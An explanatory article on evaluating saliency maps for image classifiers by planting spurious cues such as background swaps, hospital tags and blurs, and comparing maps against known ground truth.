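# Testing saliency maps on image classifiers with planted faults

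## Attribution maps and the hope of finding faults with them

An attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap, gives each pixel of an input image a score for how much it contributed to an image classifier's output. Software usually displays the scores as colours, brightest where the contribution was largest. Attribution maps are a type of post hoc explanation, which means that people compute them after the model has been trained and without changing it. Researchers and engineers, notably in medicine, use them to look for faults in a model before it does harm. To test whether the maps work for this, researchers have deliberately put faults into classifiers and checked whether anyone could tell from the maps.

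### From pixels to class scores

To a computer a photograph is a long list of numbers, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, with three numbers per pixel if the image is in colour. An image classifier is a function that turns this list into one number for each class, the class score $S_c(x)$. Its answer is the class with the highest score:

$$\text{class}(x) = \arg\max_c S_c(x)$$

The classifier computes its scores from the pixels through many layers of simple arithmetic. Weighted sums alternate with a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels that people gave to the training images. Nobody can tell by reading the weights why the classifier labeled a photograph of a beagle "beagle". An attribution map supplements the label and scores with a claim about where in the image a score came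 from.

### How the maps come about

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a case in which the answer is easy. If the class score were a plain weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would tell how much its pixel matters. A deep network is nothing so simple, but very close to any one image it behaves roughly like a weighted sum, and the weights of that local approximation are the derivatives of the score. This gives the **gradient** map:

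$$M_i(x) = \left| \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

A pixel scores high if a tiny change in it would move the class score a lot.

Gradient maps tend to look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, traced at least some of the speckle to derivatives that swing sharply when the image changes by amounts too small for a person to see. **SmoothGrad** therefore averages the gradient maps of $n$ copies of the image, each with fresh random noise $\epsilon_k$ added to it:

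$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Smilkov and colleagues found that the maps looked best with noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range, and that using more than about 50 copies brought little visible gain. They had no ground truth to compare the maps with, and a planted fault is one way to supply it.

A different trouble with gradients is that they can vanish where a pixel matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a network with a single input, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$. Its output climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason why the output is 1. **Integrated Gradients** adds up the gradients along the straight line from a neutral baseline image $x'$, usually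 all black, to the real image:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Each pixel thus gets credit for what it added to the score as the image faded in from black. In the toy network, the input now correctly gets a credit of 1. The credits always sum to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's, a property called completeness. However, because of the factor in front, a pixel that is black in both the image and the baseline gets zero credit, whatever its role.

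**LIME** does without gradients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cut the image into patches of similar pixels (superpixels), grey out random selections of them, and record how the classifier's output $f$ changes. They then fit a simple model $g$ to the results:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $z'$ is a list of ones for kept patches and zeros for greyed-out ones, $z$ is the resulting image, $\pi_x$ gives more weight to images close to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated models. The weight of a patch in $g$ measures how much its presence raises the output. Ten years later, *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) still describes the procedure as segmentation, perturbation and local fit. Ribeiro and colleagues point out a limit that matters for finding faults. If a model labels every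 sepia-toned photograph "retro", no list of patches can explain that, because the sepia is everywhere.

**SHAP**, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for sharing out the winnings of a team. With $F$ the set of all $M$ patches or pixels, and $v(S)$ the output expected when only the members of $S$ are known, the share of member $i$ is

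$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M - |S| - 1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

This is the difference $i$ makes when it joins, averaged over every order in which the members can join one at a time. For an image, the sum has far too many terms to compute exactly, so Kernel SHAP estimates it using LIME's regression with different weights.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients both rest on axioms that sound reasonable, yet the two methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients credits the whole output to $x_1$, the input that sets the minimum, while the Shapley value, the game-theoretic rule behind SHAP, splits it evenly. Neither answer is wrong, so a decision may not have a single true map.

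**Grad-CAM**, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, proposed, works near the end of the network and not at the pixels. A late layer holds a set of small grids $A^k$, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score over its $Z$ cells, adds the grids up and keeps the positive part:

$$L = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

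The map shows where in the image the patterns that favour the class occur. It is coarse, only 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, so software stretches it to the image's size.

The remaining methods alter back-propagation, the procedure that computes gradients layer by layer from the score back to the pixels. **Guided Backprop**, introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), changes what happens at each ReLU. Let $a$ be the number that entered the ReLU on the way forward and $R_{\text{out}}$ the signal that arrives there on the way back. In the form that *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) gives, the rules are

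$$\text{gradient: } R_{\text{in}} = \mathbb{1}_{a>0}\, R_{\text{out}} \qquad\quad \text{Guided Backprop: } R_{\text{in}} = \mathbb{1}_{a>0}\, \max(0, R_{\text{out}})$$

Guided Backprop throws away every negative signal, so that only evidence in favour survives, and the result is a crisp picture. An older relative, Deconvnet, also discards negative signals but drops the condition on $a$. **Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) replaces the gradient altogether. It treats the class score as a quantity to share out, and divides the relevance $R_j$ of each neuron among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

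$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

where $a_i$ is the activity of a neuron and $w_{ij}$ the weight of its connection to neuron $j$. Some variants add a small constant to the denominator, others treat positive and negative contributions separately.

Several other methods are small variations on these. Input-Gradient multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, and basic LRP gives the same map on ReLU networks. SmoothGrad Squared squares the SmoothGrad map. VarGrad takes the variance of SmoothGrad's noisy gradients instead of their mean. Expected Gradients is Integrated Gradients with training images as baselines. PatternNet and PatternAttribution estimate which part of the input is signal and propagate relevance back for that part only.

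### Shortcuts, and why accuracy does not expose them

The inventors of these methods intended them partly for finding faults in models. Sundararajan and colleagues propose theirs for debugging networks, and Selvaraju and colleagues list the discovery of dataset bias among the uses of Grad-CAM. Ribeiro and colleagues, whose wolf classifier that relied on snow became the standard example, also describe a text classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was right on 94 per cent of held-out messages, but using LIME, they found that it relied on words such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurs in 22 per cent of the training messages, nearly all of them labelled "Atheism".

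This kind of fault is called a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a correlation spurious if it links the label to a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task, and uses "shortcut" for cases where a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water. Others come from how people collected the data, such as the photographers' tags in one widely used set of photographs. Training rewards correct labels however the model arrives at them, and a background or a tag is often easier to learn than the shape of a bird. Testing does not do much to reveal shortcuts, because the test images normally come from the same collection as the training images. The cue predicts the label there too, so a model that uses it scores well.

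*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) describes a model trained to detect fractures on 17,587 hip radiographs from a New York hospital system. On held-out radiographs it reached an AUC of 0.78. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random image with a fracture above a random image without one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The researchers could also predict the scanner model from the same images, with an AUC of 1.00. They then rebuilt the test set, pairing each fracture with a fracture-free radiograph from a similar patient. Matching on age and sex left the fracture AUC at 0.76. When they also matched on body mass, pain and recent falls, it dropped to 0.67. When they added hospital variables such as the scanner, the department and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, which is close to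 guessing.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, describe this case as a model that relied on the scanner type. The experiment doesn't show that, because it balanced the scanner together with a dozen or so other variables and never isolated the scanner's contribution. Not every fracture detection model fails this kind of check, either. Badgeley and colleagues ran one on another team's model, though with fewer variables to match on, and its AUC stayed at 0.99.

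They were also able to find the fault without any attribution map, because the hospital had recorded the relevant variables and they thought of balancing them. That method doesn't work when nobody has recorded the cue or thought of it. A map seems attractive in such cases because it might highlight a corner of the radiograph that contains no bone.

### Three classes of fault

Shortcuts are only one way for a classifier to go wrong. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorts faults by where they enter the process of training and using a model.

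| Class of fault | Where the defect sits | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data contamination | Training images or their labels | All birds appear against blue sky; some dogs carry the label "bird" |
| Model contamination | The model's weights | A coding error resets trained weights to random values; a layer stays frozen during training by accident |
| Test-time contamination | The images that the finished model receives | Dogs of a breed absent from the training set; images prepared differently from those used in training |

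The sorting helps answer a question that earlier work had mostly left aside, namely which explanation methods are effective for which faults. There is no reason to expect a method that picks out a suspicious background to be good at exposing a wrong label, yet people had recommended attribution maps for "debugging" as though it were one activity. A practitioner choosing among fifteen methods needs to know which ones work for a given fault.

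The three classes of fault also differ in what counts as success. If a classifier relies on the sky behind the birds, a good map should highlight the sky, so a tester can mark the correct region in advance. A wrong label or an overwritten layer has no location in the picture. For such faults, the usual test compares the faulty model's map with a map of the same image from a normal model, one without the fault. If the two maps are nearly identical, the method cannot reveal the fault. If they differ, the method might reveal it, but this isn't certain, because a person debugging a real model has no normal model to compare it with.

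### Measuring whether two maps agree

All of these tests need a number for how alike two maps are, and the 2020 study uses two. The structural similarity index, SSIM, comes from research on image quality and measures how alike two pictures look. It slides a small window over both pictures, compares them inside each window and averages the results. For the contents $p$ and $q$ of a window,

$$\text{SSIM}(p, q) = \frac{(2\mu_p\mu_q + c_1)(2\sigma_{pq} + c_2)}{(\mu_p^2 + \mu_q^2 + c_1)(\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_q^2 + c_2)}$$

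where $\mu$ is the mean brightness, $\sigma^2$ the variance, $\sigma_{pq}$ the covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that keep the fraction stable. Identical pictures score 1.

Rank correlation, in Spearman's version, disregards appearance and asks whether two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance. With $d_i$ the difference between the two ranks of pixel $i$, and no ties among $n$ pixels,

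$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse, with values near 0 for unrelated orders.

The two measures can come apart completely. Take three invented maps of nine pixels each, three rows of three, written out row by row:

| Map | Pixel scores |
|---|---|
| A | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, **1.00**, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08 |
| B | 0.08, 0.07, 0.06, 0.05, **1.00**, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 |
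| C | 0.11, 0.22, 0.33, 0.44, **1.00**, 0.56, 0.67, 0.78, 0.89 |

A and B both look like a white dot on black, and their SSIM is 0.99 when all nine pixels are treated as one window. But their eight dark pixels are ranked in opposite order, so their rank correlation is −0.40. A and C rank all nine pixels identically, so their correlation is 1, but C looks like a bright smear and their SSIM is 0.31. The mismatch between A and B is more dangerous in practice because people inspect maps by eye. Which measure deserves more trust depends on whether the faint pixels carry information or only noise, which can't be determined from either formula.

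Adebayo and colleagues offered a rule of thumb in 2022 for reading SSIM, in which 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. They credit it to their 2020 paper, which does not state these thresholds. They justify it by noting that unrelated images score close to zero, below 0.00023 for two images of random noise and below 0.005 for natural images. That baseline is lenient, because two maps of the same photograph can share outlines that come from the photograph and not from the models. Smilkov and colleagues point out that multiplying gradients by pixel values can add an edge from the image to the map even where the gradients have none. A "moderate" 0.5 between two such maps is therefore weaker evidence that the models work alike than the comparison with unrelated images suggests.

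## Planting a false cue and proving that the classifier uses it

To judge whether a saliency map is right, a tester has to know what the classifier bases its answers on. Nobody knows this in advance for a shortcut that arose by accident, so researchers plant one. They choose a feature unrelated to the task, add it to the training images of one class so that it predicts the label, and train a classifier on the resulting dataset. The classifier will probably learn to use this planted cue, but it may not. If it ignores the cue, a map that doesn't highlight the cue is correct, and a tester who assumes otherwise will mark it wrong. The last step is therefore to check from the classifier's behaviour, without using any saliency map, that it relies on the cue.

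### From skies to hospital tags

In 2020 Adebayo and colleagues planted false cues in the backgrounds of images. They cut the animals out of 5,000 photographs of dogs and 5,000 of birds, using outlines supplied with the image collections. They then pasted the birds onto skies and the dogs onto a bamboo forest, and trained a small network to tell birds from dogs using 4,300 images per class. For their experiment with human users, they also built a version with ten dog breeds and ten backgrounds, including a waterfall, a canyon and sand dunes.

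Two years later Adebayo and colleagues turned to cues that look more like accidents of data collection. One was a hospital tag, the letters "MGH" pasted onto an X-ray. Another was a pair of vertical stripes. The last was a blur applied to the background, which they class as non-visible because people do not readily notice it. They planted these cues in three tasks:

- estimating bone age from X-rays of children's hands, in five stages from infancy to after puberty (12,282 training images);
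- grading arthritis from knee X-rays, on a scale from 0 to 4 (5,778 training images);
- naming the breed of a dog, out of ten.

Only one class received the cue. In the main experiments on hands it was the pre-puberty class, and on knees it was grade 2.

In the birds-and-dogs data, every training image carries a cue, so a network could do the whole task from backgrounds without learning what a bird looks like. In the hospital-tag data, only one of the five age groups carries a cue, so the network has to learn something about bones to tell the other four apart. The resulting model resembles the kind that worries hospitals, one that is mostly competent but goes wrong when a tag appears. However, the network has two sources of evidence for the tagged age group, the tag and the bones, which makes it harder to say what a correct map looks like.

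### A score for reliance

The behavioural test of 2022 is the spurious score. It starts from images that do not contain the cue and that the classifier does not already assign to the cue's class. The tester adds the cue to each of them and counts how many move to that class. With $f(x)$ the class that the classifier picks for image $x$, $j$ the class of the cue, and $x \oplus c$ the same image with cue $c$ added,

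$$\text{SC}_{c,j}(f) = P\big[\, f(x \oplus c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j \,\big]$$

Adebayo and colleagues count a model as cue-reliant if it scores above 0.85 for one of the cues. They count it as normal if it scores below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

Suppose a tester has 200 hand X-rays without tags, and the classifier assigns 40 of them to pre-puberty. The tester pastes the tag onto the other 160, and the classifier now assigns 144 of them to pre-puberty. The score is 144/160 = 0.90, so the model is cue-reliant. If only 8 had changed, the score would be 8/160 = 0.05, and the model would pass as normal for this cue and class. A model that scores 0.5 is neither cue-reliant nor normal. The tester leaves out the original 40 because counting them would inflate the score. With all 200 images counted, the model with only 8 changes would have scored (40 + 8)/200 = 0.24 and failed the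 test, although the tag hardly affected it.

The score also counts images that any alteration would have moved, because some X-rays lie close to the border between two age groups and a tag may cover something that the network needs. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, includes a comparison rate for a similar reason. It checks whether the classifier predicts the cue's label more often on training texts whose correct label contradicts the cue than on texts without the cue. In the X-ray experiments, the normal models provide a partial control. The same tag moves fewer than one in ten of their images, so it doesn't push hands towards pre-puberty unless a model has learned to connect the two. A stricter control would be to test the cue-reliant model on images with an unfamiliar mark of the same size. If these also moved to pre-puberty, the model would be responding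 to pasted marks in general and not to this tag.

Researchers still use the same basic construction. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an experiment that plants a patch on the dogs in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and then adds the patch to ships to test whether it is enough to make the network classify them as dogs. The experiment varies the share of images that carry the patch. It also measures accuracy on dogs without the patch, which the spurious score leaves out, to check whether the network can still recognize dogs when the cue is missing.

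### The dispute over the correct map

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) points out that "ground truth" can mean either the features that are responsible for the label or the features that the model actually uses. If a model relies on a false cue, its saliency map should show that cue, even though the cue isn't responsible for the label. But it is hard to establish which features a model uses.

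To check whether the birds-and-dogs network used the background, Adebayo and colleagues showed it skies and bamboo forests without any animals. It gave the label that went with the background 97 per cent of the time. Accuracy was also 97 per cent when the animals were pasted back onto their usual backgrounds. They concluded that the network had learned the background, and drew up a reference map that assigns all importance to the background. They also used a softer reference, in which they weighted the background by the map that the method being tested produced for the empty scene, so each method was partly scored against its own output.

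Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) extended the original test in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*. They trained a model on the same dataset, and it scored high on backgrounds alone, on animals alone, and on both together. The 97 per cent score on bare backgrounds therefore shows that the background is sufficient for the answer, but not that the network ignores the animal. If either one is enough, a map that highlights the dog isn't wrong, but a tester who compares it with the reference map will still penalise it.

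They also noticed that the background pixels in the reference map can reveal the object's shape. Cutting a dog out of a bamboo forest leaves a dog-shaped hole, and a network could recognise the dog from the edge of that hole. A map that marks only "background" pixels may therefore still describe a network that relies on the dog.

These objections are right about the answer key, but they don't refute the weaker claim that the network learned to use the background. The 2020 tests lacked images in which the object and background pointed to different classes, such as a bird on bamboo. The spurious score tests such a conflict by adding the pre-puberty tag to X-rays of hands that the model would otherwise place in another age group. If the model follows the tag in more than 85 per cent of these cases, the tag is more than sufficient for the prediction, because it outweighs the bones. On a tagged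 X-ray of a child who really is in the pre-puberty group, however, the tag and the bones point to the same class, so it is again unclear how much credit the bones should get.

### Making the cue the only way to succeed

Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by removing the competing evidence. They scrape 1,200 photographs of each of several bird species from Flickr and set up tasks that each pair two easily confused species, such as two kinds of tern. Before training, they randomly reassign the labels, so that each image keeps its label with probability $r$ and otherwise gets the label of the other species. They then add the cue according to the new label. At $r = 0.5$ the new labels are random, so nothing about the bird predicts them.

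This puts a ceiling on what a classifier can achieve without the cue. Imagine one that recognises every bird perfectly. If it names the true species, it matches the new label with probability $r$, and if it always names the other species, with probability $1 - r$. It cannot do better than

$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1 - r)$$

With more than two classes, each class has some probability of receiving each label, and the largest of these probabilities is the ceiling on expected accuracy without the cue. A classifier whose expected accuracy is above this ceiling must be getting the extra accuracy from the cue.

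On a finite test set, luck can carry a classifier over the ceiling. The chance that one which ignores the cue gets at least a share $p$ of $N$ test images right is at most

$$\sum_{n=\lfloor pN \rfloor}^{N} \binom{N}{n} (p^*)^n (1 - p^*)^{N-n}$$

Each pair of species has 200 test images. At $r = 0.5$, the chance of getting 120 of them right (60 per cent) without the cue is about 0.003. Zhou and colleagues kept only models with more than 95 per cent accuracy, which 70 per cent of their runs reached. For 190 correct answers out of 200 the formula gives:

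| $r$ | Ceiling without the cue | Largest chance of reaching 95 per cent by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $1.5 \times 10^{-44}$ |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | $6 \times 10^{-19}$ |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.008 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |

The last row describes the birds-and-dogs data. Nobody changed those labels, so the ceiling is 100 per cent and high accuracy doesn't prove that the classifier uses the cue. The guarantee is already weak at $r = 0.9$, since a tester who trained a hundred models could expect about one to pass the threshold by luck.

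It remains to say where a correct map should put its score. Zhou and colleagues define the effective region of a change as the set of pixels that it alters. If $x^{(l)}$ is image $x$ after change $l$, then

$$\phi_l(x) = \{\, i : x^{(l)}_i \neq x_i \,\}, \qquad \phi_\cup(x) = \bigcup_l \phi_l(x)$$

The joint effective region $\phi_\cup$ contains every pixel that the change for any class can alter, and a correct map should put nearly all of its score there. The union is necessary because a model can use the absence of a cue. Suppose that images of one class have a watermark along the top edge and images of the other class have one along the bottom. A model can recognise the second class by its empty top edge. A map that highlights this empty strip is correct, even though nothing was added there, but a tester who accepts only the bottom edge will call it a mistake. Similarly, an empty corner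 where the hospital tag would be is a good reason for a model not to answer "pre-puberty".

The cues were a blurred periphery, a darkened centre, a colour shift or noise in a vertical stripe, and a watermark made of the letters "IMG" and four random digits. The watermark appeared at a random spot inside a rectangle, so its effective region was the whole rectangle.

This is a much better guarantee than a test on empty backgrounds, but it covers only the classifier's answers, while attribution maps explain its scores. A bird's feathers may still slightly raise or lower the class score without ever changing the answer, and a faithful map would show some of that effect. A small amount of credit outside the effective region therefore doesn't prove that the map is wrong, but a large amount is hard to justify when the model's success depends on the cue.

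At $r = 0.5$, however, the task no longer makes sense, because there is no genuine evidence for the label, whereas a real dataset has such evidence alongside the shortcut. Zhou and colleagues therefore also trained models with $r$ between 0.5 and 1, where the bird still helps. They calculated how much credit the cue deserves using the Shapley value, the rule behind SHAP, which here averages what the cue adds to accuracy on its own and what it adds once the bird is visible. For a perfect classifier and $r = 0.8$, the cue on its own lifts accuracy from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 0.5. Once the bird is visible, the cue lifts accuracy from at most 0.8 to 1, a gain of at least 0.2. The average is at least 0.35, which is 70 per cent of the total gain of 0.5. In general, the cue's share is at least $1.5 - r$.

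At $r = 1$ this is one half, so under this rule a map of the birds-and-dogs network could give the animal up to half the credit and still count as correct. But Zhou and colleagues leave open whether the rule is reasonable here.

### Pasted objects, simulated rules and hand-set weights

Other designs trade certainty against realism differently. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, aim only to establish which of two networks relies more on an object. Their benchmark, BAM, has 100,000 images, each showing one of ten kinds of object (such as a dog or a backpack) in one of ten kinds of scene (such as a bedroom or a corn field), with 1,000 images of every pairing. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell to chance and the scene network's did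 not drop. When they replaced the scenes with grey, the opposite happened. So a dog matters more to the object network than to the scene network, and a good saliency method should give it more credit in the object network. They do not claim to know how much credit it should get in either network.

Zhou and colleagues object that a network may fail on altered images because they look unlike anything in its training data, not because they lack the information it relied on. Dogs on plain grey are certainly odd, but the objection is less serious here because the dataset is balanced. Every object appears equally often in every scene, so objects cannot help to predict scenes, and the scene network's accuracy must come from the scenery.

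The objection that a network may use a cue less than its designers expect has more force against a second BAM experiment, in which Yang and Kim varied how many scene classes contained a dog. When dogs appeared in all the bamboo forests and nowhere else, the dog was a true planted cue. Removing it lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97 to 78 per cent. The network had learned to use the dog but still classified most bamboo forests correctly without it, so a reference map that attributed its predictions entirely to the dog would have been wrong. When dogs appeared in all ten classes, removing them lowered accuracy by only about two points. The order of these drops is roughly what the design predicts, which is enough to support a claim about the dog's relative importance.

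In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021) use simple artificial images instead of photographs so that they can check all of a network's behaviour. Each image is a black square, 64 pixels on a side, with up to three white objects at random places: a letter, a large box and a small box. The letter can be A, B or absent, and each box can be present or absent, which makes twelve combinations. A rule assigns a label to each combination, and a network learns from the labelled images. The simplest rules depend on one object, for example "answer 1 if the large box is present". Others are conditional. In one, the answer depends on the large box if the small box is present, and on the letter otherwise.

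After training, Kim and colleagues test the network on new images of each combination that the rule covers. They can also generate images that differ in a single object to confirm that this object changes the network's answer. No test on photographs is as thorough, because nobody can list everything a photograph might contain. The design also covers reasoning that depends on several parts of an image together, which cues such as skies and tags do not.

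The answer key lists no object to highlight when an answer depends on something being absent. Under the rule about the large box, for example, an image without that box gets the answer 0. The box could have appeared almost anywhere, so the effective region would cover nearly the whole picture.

White boxes on a black background are also very different from X-rays. Kim and colleagues found that the maps did worse when they replaced the black with photographs of baseball stadiums. They regard scores on the plain images as a rough, optimistic upper bound on scores for real images.

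Even a network that has passed all these checks may not use the pixels its designers intended. A network that reliably detects a square may be using only its corners. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, conclude that designed data can never guarantee the ground truth as long as the network is free to learn its own solution. They illustrate this with a network trained on images with one object in the centre and another near the edge, each of which predicted the class. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy and maintained it when shown only the edge objects, but did no better than chance when shown only the central ones. The experiment proves that a network can ignore half of the evidence, but it used a single training image per class, so it does not indicate how often this happens in practice.

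Zhang and colleagues list the label reassignment design among those without a guarantee, which is only partly fair. High accuracy on reassigned labels proves that the network uses the effective region, but not that it uses all of it. It is therefore reasonable to require that a map not extend far outside the watermark, but a mistake to require that it cover the whole watermark.

Their own solution is to do without training and set the weights by hand. The task is to name the colour that covers the most pixels among several coloured patches. For whole numbers, two ReLU steps are enough to test whether $x$ is greater than $i$, and the difference between two such tests picks out one exact number $N$:

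$$I_{>i}(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x - i) - \text{ReLU}(x - i - 1)\big), \qquad I_N(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

With $N = 5$, the inputs 4, 5 and 6 give 0, 1 and 0. A pixel with the colour values $(r, g, b)$ matches the target colour $(R, G, B)$ only if all three agree:

$$C(r, g, b) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

Later layers add up the matches for each colour to get the class scores. Each pixel of a patch adds exactly one to the score of its colour, so all patch pixels matter equally. We don't know the importance of each pixel this precisely for any trained network.

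Zhang and colleagues gave one such network 17 layers and about 675,000 weights to give it the size and general shape of a small image classifier. They also added channels that react erratically to unfamiliar colours, as trained networks often do with unfamiliar images. They concede that it doesn't fully resemble a trained network, and they use it only as a sanity check. Failing on it shows that an attribution method doesn't work for every network of this type, but a method that passes may still fail on a network that learned its own weights.

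## Whether maps show a planted cue the tester already knows

After planting a cue and showing that a classifier relies on it, testers can compute an attribution map for an image that contains the cue and check whether the map highlights it. This is the easiest test of a map because the cue is in the image and the tester knows where it is. Most methods pass to some degree if the cue is conspicuous, but their scores depend heavily on the kind of cue and on how the tester compares the maps with the right answer.

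### Sky and bamboo

In 2020 Adebayo and colleagues ran 15 methods on 190 images from their birds-and-dogs data: the gradient, SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad Squared, VarGrad, Input-Gradient, Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients, LIME, Kernel SHAP, Guided Backprop, Deconvnet, PatternNet, PatternAttribution and two versions of LRP. They used SSIM to compare each map with their two reference maps. The strict one is a mask that is white over the background and black over the animal. The lenient one is the same mask weighted by the method's own map of the empty scene.

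| Method | SSIM with the strict mask | SSIM with the lenient mask |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Input-Gradient | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad Squared | 0.063 | 0.89 |

The seven methods left out of the table scored between 0.51 and 0.69 with the strict mask and between 0.82 and 0.85 with the lenient one. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps show the false background and that the two masks give similar evidence.

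For two of the methods, VarGrad and SmoothGrad Squared, SSIM scores clearly aren't a good measure of where the map assigns credit. VarGrad came second to last with the strict mask and first with the lenient one, although its maps were the same both times. This is probably because both methods square numbers, which shrinks small values much more than large ones (0.5 becomes 0.25, but 0.1 becomes 0.01). The result is a nearly black map with a few bright specks. Such a map looks nothing like a solid white background, so it scores close to zero with the strict mask. It scores high with the lenient mask because that mask comes from another nearly black map by the same method, and SSIM treats two black windows as identical.

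A strict score of about 0.7, the best of the 15 methods, also doesn't prove that a map distinguishes the animal from the background. Adebayo and colleagues calibrated the strict scores with maps of random noise, which scored 0.000003, but a map that is white everywhere also contains no information and can score far higher. It matches the strict mask perfectly over the background and fails over the animal, so its SSIM is roughly the share of the picture that the background fills. If the animal takes up 30 per cent of the picture, the white map scores about 0.7. The strict mask may also be wrong, since the network could have used the animal too.

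### Visible tags and diffuse blurs

For their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues gave the test a name, the known spurious signal detection measure, or K-SSD. Let $M_f$ be the map that a method produces for a cue-reliant model $f$, and $m_c$ a mask that is white where the cue is and black elsewhere. For an image $x \oplus c$ with the cue added,

$$\text{K-SSD} = \text{SSIM}\big(M_f(x \oplus c),\; m_c\big)$$

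The map has to explain the score of the class that goes with the cue. The results for each of the four methods tested are averages over five trained models per setting.

| Task | Cue | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Knee X-rays | Tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Dog breeds | Tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
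| Hand X-rays | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Knee X-rays | Blur | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Dog breeds | Blur | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

On the paper's scale for interpreting SSIM, the maps resemble the tag moderately to strongly and the blurred background weakly at best. Results for the vertical stripes were similar to those for the tag. Guided Backprop had the highest K-SSD score for the tag in all three tasks, although some maps that contain no information about the model also score high.

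The low scores for the blur are somewhat uncertain, because another table in the appendix gives blur scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays. The two tables roughly agree on the scores for the tag. Adebayo and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, but they conclude, in line with the low scores, that all the methods struggle with the blur.

There are two good reasons to expect a gap of this kind. First, a tag is small and has sharp edges, so a few hundred pixels carry all the evidence and changing any of them can noticeably move the class score. A blur spreads the evidence over the whole background, where each pixel matters only a little and may look faint in the map beside the bones or the dog. Second, blur is a relation between neighbouring pixels, so a map with one score per pixel cannot express it.

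Part of the gap may also come from SSIM. The mask for the blur is one large white area, so a speckled map loses points for its dark gaps even if every speck lies in the background. SSIM can't explain the whole gap, though, because the sky and bamboo forest backgrounds in the 2020 test were also large areas, and 13 of the 15 methods scored at least 0.44 there. Those backgrounds were enough to solve the whole task, whereas the blur marked only one of several classes.

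### Counting credit inside a region

Zhou and colleagues avoid the problems of comparing pictures by adding up the scores. The attribution share of a region $F$, which they write Attr%, is the fraction of the map's total absolute score that falls inside it. With $s_i$ the score of pixel $i$ and $D$ the number of pixels,

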